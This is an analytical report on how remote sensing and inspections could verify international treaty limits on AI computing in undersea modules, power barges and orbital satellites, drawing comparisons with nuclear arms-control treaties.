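The undersea data centre at Lingang shows how far published figures can differ from what is installed. Before the centre opened, the company told Scientific American, in *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool*, that the first phase would have 198 racks, enough for 396 to 792 AI-capable servers. Huanqiu, whose reporter went aboard in 2026, reports 192 racks and 2,000 servers. Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center has entered full operation* also reports nearly 2,000 servers and describes a 24 MW facility. Назаров's *192 сервера и нулевые затраты энергии* gives 192 servers in the headline but 192 racks in the text.

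| Source | Racks | Servers | Power | Power per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, design | 198 | 396–792 | 2.3 MW (from other reports) | 2.9–5.8 kW |
| Huanqiu | 192 | 2,000 | 2.3 MW installed | 1.2 kW |
| Tom's Hardware | not given | nearly 2,000 | 24 MW | 12 kW |
| Назаров, headline | 192 in the text | 192 | 2.3 MW (from other reports) | 12 kW |

Huanqiu's figures are the most consistent. It gives about 12 kilowatts per rack, and 192 racks at that power total 2.3 MW, the installed capacity it reports for the first phase. The 24 MW figure is the planned capacity of the whole project. Like Tom's Hardware, Fierce Network's *China's HiCloud goes under the sea with new data center* mistakenly described a 24 MW pod as already running. Tom's Hardware may also have mixed up two sites, since it puts the modules 35 metres down, the depth MERICS gives for the older centre off Hainan.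 Huanqiu gives 10 metres for Lingang.

Lingang's installed 2.3 MW gives each of its 2,000 servers about 1.2 kilowatts, so most are probably ordinary servers. That power could run at most about 1,600 H100s, even if the module held nothing else. An analyst who divided 24 MW by 2,000 servers would get 12 kilowatts each, about right for a server with eight powerful AI chips, and would wrongly conclude that Lingang had 16,000 such chips. Lingang's density of about ten servers to a rack is unremarkable, since Hainan's cabins hold up to 500 in 24 racks. Some of Lingang's servers have AI chips, since the Lin-gang Special Area says tenants use them for work that includes developing language models, but nobody has published how many.

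The company's spokesperson told Scientific American that the centre could do the equivalent of training GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, in a day. OpenAI has not published how much computing that model took, but training its predecessor, GPT-3, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,600 H100s would need almost six days to perform that many. The full 24 MW facility could do it in little more than half a day, so the claim fits the planned full facility better than the first phase.

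### How the errors add up

On land, the power estimate is the best-tested part of the conversion. At sea and in orbit, analysts would need evidence other than fan counts, and they would have no published record of how accurate their estimates are. The table applies the conversion to a gas-burning barge, with power estimated from a year's fuel deliveries, and to the 10,000 reference satellites, with power estimated from the area of their solar arrays in constant sunlight. In both cases it assumes that pumps and other equipment use a tenth as much power as the computers.

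| Step | Barge at sea | 10,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Good chance if moored and someone images the area | Near certain for objects this large |
| Electricity supply | 87–150 MW, depending on generator efficiency | 0.72–1.28 GW, depending on the solar cells |
| Power for computers | 79–136 MW on average | 0.65–1.16 GW at most |
| Installed capacity | 99–227 MW, if average use is 60–80% | 0.65–1.16 GW, if the arrays have no spare capacity |
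| Type of chip | 480–1,240 H100-equivalents per MW | The same, but no newer than the launch date |
| Result, if all are AI chips | 47,000–280,000 H100-equivalents | 0.31–1.4 million H100-equivalents |
| Result, if none are | 0 | 0 |

The true values would fall at the ends of these ranges only if every error were in the same direction, which is unlikely, so they are probably nearer the middle. Using a thermal image of the barge's plume instead of fuel records would add a factor of three in uncertainty, because the thickness of the warm layer is unknown.

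Better power measurements would still leave computing capacity uncertain. If analysts knew the barge's installed power capacity exactly but not its chips, their highest estimate would be 2.6 times the lowest. If they knew the chips but had only the fuel records, the ratio would be 2.3. For the satellites, knowing the chips would cut the ratio from 4.6 to 1.8. None of the sensors described here could identify the chips, but purchase records, a defector or a look inside one unit before launch could.

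## How a limit on computing could be written so that remote sensing can check it

A treaty's drafters can choose what to limit and what owners must leave in view, although they cannot make the chips inside a hull visible. SALT's negotiators limited silos because satellites could count them. Most researchers who have proposed AI treaties have instead chosen a limit for its effect on risk and then looked for ways to check it.

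### What the AI proposals expect of remote sensing

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, five of which a state could use without another's permission. They call all five national technical means, though the usual sense of the term covers only remote sensing and energy monitoring, not whistleblowers, customs data or financial records. They consider infrared imaging particularly promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. But one evasion technique they list is pumping the heat into a large body of water, which a seawater-cooled barge does anyway. Another is putting the data centre inside a power station, which is much like mooring computing barges beside a gas-burning power vessel.

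Scher and Thiergart rate both visual and infrared satellite imagery as highly feasible within a year. By "high" they mean that no major technical obstacle remains, and they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The rating therefore covers whether states could start using the satellites, not how well the imagery would identify AI data centres. Scher and Thiergart think imagery is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

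Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification because a determined state could evade satellite detection. They write that imagery and open sources "would struggle to find data centers that are underwater". However, few companies have experience building such centres, so a state that hired one of these companies would give its employees a chance to report the project.

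*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these three, and six of the eight rely partly on satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find land-based data centres larger than about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the test behind this figure, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Cooling towers explain much of the difference. A 10 MW AI data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower on such a small building is unusual, since only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. A 1 MW data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

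Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on one analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. With active concealment, they would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The figure also doesn't apply at sea or in orbit. Analysts could miss the purpose of a 100 MW barge because it needs no cooling towers, while tracking networks would easily find a satellite with only 100 kW of power.

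The most detailed study of seabed data centers, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, concludes that a state could hide a working cluster on the seabed but would have trouble building and repairing it unseen. It recommends watching shipyards and cable-laying ships, and considers underground sites and disguised factories more likely ways to cheat.

### Limits that sensors cannot check

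Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits. One would ban computing faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, and another faster than 10²⁰. These speeds equal those of about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit operations.

Even if monitors established that a barge used exactly 100 MW for AI computing, they could not determine by remote sensing which chips it ran. The barge would comply with the higher limit if it ran Huawei chips like those at Horinger, but would far exceed it if it ran B200s.

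The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar difficulty with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismometers could record an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but Silverstein explains that estimates of its size depended on assumptions about the rock and water at the test site. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed to let each other take measurements at the test sites.

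### Choosing a unit to count

A treaty could instead limit something that sensors can measure and accept a looser connection to computing capacity. The table compares the main candidates.

| Unit | Can remote sensors measure it? | How well does it track computing capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No | Well, if the type is known |
| Megawatts of IT power | Only as an upper limit or a rough range | Within a factor of about 2.6 across current chips |
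| Facilities or hulls | Yes, once analysts have identified them | Poorly, since one vessel may have 30 kW and another 100 MW |
| Satellites | Yes | Poorly across designs, well within one design |
| Solar array area | Yes, often to within about 5 per cent | As an upper limit on power |
| Radiator area | Yes, at close range | As an upper limit on heat, if the maximum temperature is known |

Chips are the best unit if inspectors can count them. Scher and Thiergart also point out that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to computers that do no AI work. A treaty that limited all data centres would require inspectors to enter thousands of irrelevant buildings, some of which house classified government networks.

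Solar array area is the best unit for a limit on orbital computing if inspectors have no access to the satellites. A treaty could limit a state's computing satellites to 230,000 square metres of array in constant sunlight. That area would supply 100 MW with the best common space cells, or about 57 MW with cheap cells like those reported for AI1. The rule would penalise owners of cheap cells, but nobody would need to know which cells a satellite carried.

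Using the areas of both the solar array and the radiators would give a fairer count. At 350 K, about the hottest that chips are likely to allow, a flat radiator sheds roughly 1.5 kilowatts per square metre of panel. The treaty could count each satellite at the lower of the power its array could supply and the heat its radiators could shed at that temperature. A satellite with a 400 kW array and 110 square metres of radiator panel would count as 168 kW. Like the ABM Treaty's formula for radars, this rule would use quantities that outsiders can estimate. Designs with the chips behind the solar cells have no separate radiators, so the rule would need an exception that counts them by array area alone.

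A fixed limit on power or area allows more computing as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt improving about 1.6 times a year, while AI 2027's forecast uses 1.35. At these rates, a fixed limit would allow between 4.5 and 10 times as much computing after five years. The drafters could lower the limit by a set percentage each year, but they would have to guess the rate of progress in advance.

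### One large cluster or many small ones

If a treaty allowed up to 10 MW per hull, an owner could split a 100 MW cluster across ten hulls, or across 500 of the vessels Panthalassa plans. Scher and Thiergart describe the same tactic on land, with twenty sites of 5,000 H100s replacing one site of 100,000. Each site would need about 6 MW, which is below the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable. Even if splitting the cluster raised its cost by 30 per cent, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

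A limit on the number of hulls would discourage states from splitting computing across many hulls but encourage them to build larger ones. SALT I had a similar effect, since it limited launchers and both sides kept adding warheads to each missile. A limit on each state's total capacity would remove the incentive to do either, but monitors would then have to find every unit, however small. That is realistic in orbit but much less so at sea.

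Another option is to set the threshold so low that size hardly matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kW, so an AI1 satellite would exceed the threshold five times over, and even Ocean 3, at 30 kW, could exceed it. Monitors would only have to identify such objects as AI computers, not measure them. This suits remote sensing of objects in orbit, where a purpose-built computing satellite is fairly recognisable, but it would not help monitors find a few dozen chips on an ordinary cargo ship.

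A limit could apply SALT II's counting rule for missile launchers to fleets of satellites or vessels. Once a state had operated one unit of a given design as an AI computer, every unit of that design would count at its full capacity. To exempt some units, the owner would have to make them different in a way that others could observe and that affected what they could do, such as by fitting smaller radiators rather than a dummy antenna.

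### Adapting the older treaty tools

Most measures in the nuclear treaties have a workable counterpart for computing, although these counterparts would require different things of a barge, a submerged module and a satellite.

| Measure | Barge | Submerged module | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Tolerate aircraft, ships and drones outside a small safety zone | Leave agreed hydrophones in place | Do not jam or dazzle sensors |
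| No deliberate concealment | Keep the transponder on and electrical equipment uncovered | Mark the site with a buoy and on charts | Do not cover radiators or fit dummy antennas |
| Declaration | Position, power supply, number and type of chips | The same, with the cable route | Orbit, panel areas, number and type of chips |
| Display on request | Open hatches, then run at full declared power | Raise a module that the other side chooses | Hold panels face-on to an inspecting satellite |
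| Advance notice | Leaving the yard, towing, replacing chips | Laying cables, lowering or raising modules | Launches and large changes of orbit |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues copies the ABM Treaty's wording on using NTM and not interfering with them. That wording would be nearly enough for a satellite, since inspectors would mostly observe it from other orbits or from the ground. At sea, the drafters would also have to limit the size of any exclusion zone, or an owner could keep ships and drones too far away to observe much.

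Non-interference alone is not enough for submerged modules. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that a hydrophone could detect the hum of a large cluster's transformers from roughly 5 to 20 km. To hear a cluster close to shore, monitors would have to place the hydrophone inside the coastal state's territorial sea, which extends 22 km, so they would need that state's consent. The paper suggests that the treaty provide for seabed hydrophones or regular surveys by underwater drones. Covering 1,000 km of coast with a single row of hydrophones would take about 50 of them if each had a range of 10 km. Since other equipment makes the same hum, a drone with sonar would still have to identify the source. A state that rejected such a clause would at least attract suspicion.

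A ban on concealment can conflict with environmental regulation. Regulators often want outfalls to mix warm water quickly with the sea, and a pipe that does this also hides the heat from satellites. The drafters could hardly ban such pipes, but they could require the owner to declare the pipe and install a flow meter and thermometers that monitors could read, although this would no longer be remote sensing.

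A treaty could require owners to declare every floating or orbiting AI computer above a low threshold. An undeclared one would then be a violation whatever its exact size. Without this rule, a state that found a suspicious barge would have to show that it contained AI chips and that they exceeded the limit. Monitors could also compare declared sites with imagery. If an owner declared 50 MW but the barge received enough fuel for 100 MW, the owner would have to explain the difference. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing declared chips with measured power in the same way for data centres on land.

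Governments may not declare everything. States must already register objects they launch into space, but Silverstein finds that the advanced space powers are among the most careless about it, partly because they do not want to discuss classified satellites.

Displays would prove less for chips than they did for missile launchers, because an operator can switch off chips in seconds and a display would reveal little about what a facility had been doing. Displays would be more useful for calibration. Monitors could record a barge's exhaust, transformers and warm water while it ran at its declared full power, then use those records as a baseline for judging later images.

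Raising a module is more burdensome. Subsea Cloud, an American company, claims it could retrieve one of its pods in 4 to 16 hours, but it has not demonstrated this at scale. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* assumes 75 to 100 pods for a large cluster, so raising one at random would interrupt only about 1 per cent of the computing.

Advance notice works best when few companies can do the work. The same study counts about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables a large seabed cluster would need. A treaty could require the owners of these ships to report every such cable job in advance and keep the ships' transponders on. This rule would miss cables laid before the treaty took effect, and a cable laid for a real wind farm could also serve a data centre. States that subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct, a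 political commitment from 2002, already agree to announce their launches in advance, and a treaty could build on that practice.

A commission for disputed cases would need deadlines, because computers can do damage while diplomats negotiate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a useful rule. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, the owner must power down chips whose use nobody can verify, and monitors must keep checking that they stay off. Remote sensors are much better suited to checking that chips are off than to measuring capacity. A satellite's radiators go cold when its chips stop, and an isolated barge that has shut down needs hardly any fuel. Seabed modules are again the exception, though the transformers onshore should cool if they supply nothing else.

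### Inspection before departure or launch

Chips are easiest to count before a hull is closed or a rocket launches. Baker and colleagues note that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check a facility's design during construction for hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors in a shipyard could do the same and record the serial number of every chip.

The count stays accurate longer when the owner can't easily change the chips. A barge crew can replace them in port, so inspectors would have to seal the cabinets and return whenever the barge docked. A submerged module is the hardest of the three to observe but one of the easiest to keep track of after an inspection, because builders design it to stay sealed for three to five years and nobody can upgrade the chips without sending a ship to raise it. A satellite normally keeps the same chips until it burns up.

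For a large constellation, inspectors could open a random sample of satellites from each production batch. They would also have to make sure that the satellites they inspected were the ones that flew, by sealing them or by watching the route from factory to launch pad.

Military satellites would be a serious obstacle to inspection, since no government wants foreign inspectors near a new spy satellite. The treaty could let owners choose whether to have their satellites inspected. An inspected satellite would count at its true computing capacity, and an uninspected one would count as if its entire solar array powered AI chips. The operator of 8,000 communications satellites with 5 kW of chips on each could then accept inspection and count 40 MW, or refuse and count 200 MW, the full output of the arrays. A government with a few large military satellites could refuse inspection and add little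 to its total.

Inspectors can only examine what they know about. Remote sensing would still have to find the barge that nobody declared.

### Time to detect and time to use

Wasil and colleagues want monitors to detect a violation before the cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. Silverstein adds that the other parties need time to respond. How much time they have would depend on the limit. Four of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison limit the total number of operations used to train a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴, another proposal sets it at 10²⁵, and two more set it at 10²⁷.

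The table shows how long various clusters would take to reach those totals. It assumes B200s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, except for the 2.3 MW module, which has 1,600 H100s. It ignores delays from slow links between satellites.

| Cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100 kW satellite | 8 months | 6.6 years | 660 years |
| One 2.3 MW module | 18 days | 6 months | 50 years |
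| One 100 MW barge | 6 hours | 2.4 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 satellites | 35 minutes | 6 hours | 24 days |

The best free radar coverage returns to a place every six days, and a new barge could take a couple of months to appear in quarterly composites. Under either of the two lower limits, a 100 MW barge could therefore break the treaty before anyone noticed it had arrived. Monitors would have a fair chance of finding it in time only if the limit were 10²⁷. Computing satellites would probably need longer than the table shows, because Epoch AI estimates that training across 10,000 sites might take six times as much computing. That would stretch 24 days to almost five months.

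A longer training run also gives monitors more to observe. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A seabed cluster with similar problems would need frequent visits from repair ships or many spares. During a six-hour run, the operator could leave broken parts unrepaired.

After a violation is detected, the dispute over it can last for years. In the dispute over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States raised its concerns with Russia in May 2013, declared a violation in July 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019, according to Gleason, a space-policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation. That took six years and three months, as long as the Krasnoyarsk dispute. The Soviet government could end the Krasnoyarsk violation by demolishing the radar, but demolishing a barge would not remove copies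 of a model already trained on it.

A treaty with a low training limit has to prohibit the undeclared facility, whether or not it has started computing. Monitors would then have time to detect a floating facility during the months its hull spends in a yard and the weeks it spends under tow. They would have less warning if the owner converted an existing ship. In orbit, a fleet of 10,000 satellites would need at least 143 Starship flights, and other states could object after the first few launches.

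Controls on chip production would also leave less for remote sensing to find. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if no new chips could escape monitoring, states would only have to search for those already hidden when the treaty began. They estimate that about a million existing chips might have no traceable owner. These would fill some 15 to 20 barges of 100 MW each, so the search would still matter.

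### The argument over space treaties

Many American officials doubt that any agreement on weapons in space is verifiable. Gleason quotes the US ambassador Bruce Turner, who said in 2023 that there were "no pragmatic or proven proposals" for verifying one. The officials' main argument is that satellites have several uses. Any satellite that can manoeuvre could ram another, they say, so monitors could never tell weapons from harmless spacecraft. A limit on computing faces a similar problem, because nearly every modern satellite carries processors, and a communications satellite could carry AI chips without looking different.

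Gleason replies that whether a treaty is verifiable depends on its terms, the available technology and the trust between the parties. If sensors cannot check a proposed limit and the parties do not trust each other enough for inspections, negotiators can change the limit, as they did with the nuclear test ban in 1963. Talks had gone on for years, partly because the United States and Britain wanted 20 inspections a year to check for underground explosions and the Soviet Union would accept three. When the negotiators dropped underground tests from the ban, they finished the treaty in ten days.

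Gleason also argues that governments have used verification as an excuse. The Reagan administration publicly blamed verification for the lack of progress on limiting anti-satellite weapons, but its main concern was to protect its own plans for missile defence in space. The American standard of "effective" verification has never required catching every violation.

This is persuasive as history, but changing the limit can shift the activity to forms the limit doesn't cover. After 1963 the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and continued for decades. A computing treaty that covered only purpose-built satellites and large barges would be much easier to check, but it might similarly push AI chips onto communications satellites and ordinary ships.

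Gleason's evidence that technology has improved also applies less well to computing. American officials have publicly identified Russian satellites as weapons, in one case after a satellite fired a projectile, but a computing satellite does nothing so revealing. Gleason suggests judging a technology not only by its appearance but also by how its owner developed it, how the owner deploys it and how quickly it could switch to a forbidden use. Development records or a tight formation like Suncatcher's could help identify a computing satellite. The speed of switching is a problem, because an operator can move chips from answering users to training a model without any visible change.

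How much inspection is possible depends on how much governments trust each other. The INF Treaty allowed inspectors into missile bases only after relations between Reagan and Gorbachev had improved. Gleason suggests that where trust is low, an international organisation could send the inspectors, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, though governments would first have to agree on how to fund and run it.

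### Who sees the evidence

Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. If a treaty included the United States and China, a third country might trust each to expose the other's cheating, because both would have an interest in doing so. That seems reasonable for a flagrant violation, but either government might keep quiet to protect a trade deal or a secret sensor. Silverstein also warns that depending on one or two states could make verification political. The third country could rely on neither if the two agreed to overlook each other's barges.

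Commercial data would reduce this dependence, especially at sea. It could also leave governments less free to decide how to respond to a violation. Silverstein describes a case in which one state is willing to overlook another's minor or accidental violation, but a company publishes the evidence and creates pressure to respond. Companies might also withhold evidence to avoid embarrassing governments, which are the largest customers of many of them.

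Governments sometimes privately share sensor data that they will not publish. Scher and colleagues note in their draft treaty that governments have helped the IAEA by supplying satellite images and documents, for example on Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Silverstein considers a system in which any party could request data on a particular incident through the treaty's organisation. This would expose less than a shared database, but it would be slower and still favour states with their own sensors.

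If a government found a computing barge with a classified satellite, it could keep its own images secret by buying a commercial photograph of the same spot to show everyone else. For a computing facility in orbit, it could buy a picture of the panels from a company that photographs objects in space. Commercial measurements of the radiators' temperature would be harder to find, so evidence that the chips were running might have to stay secret.
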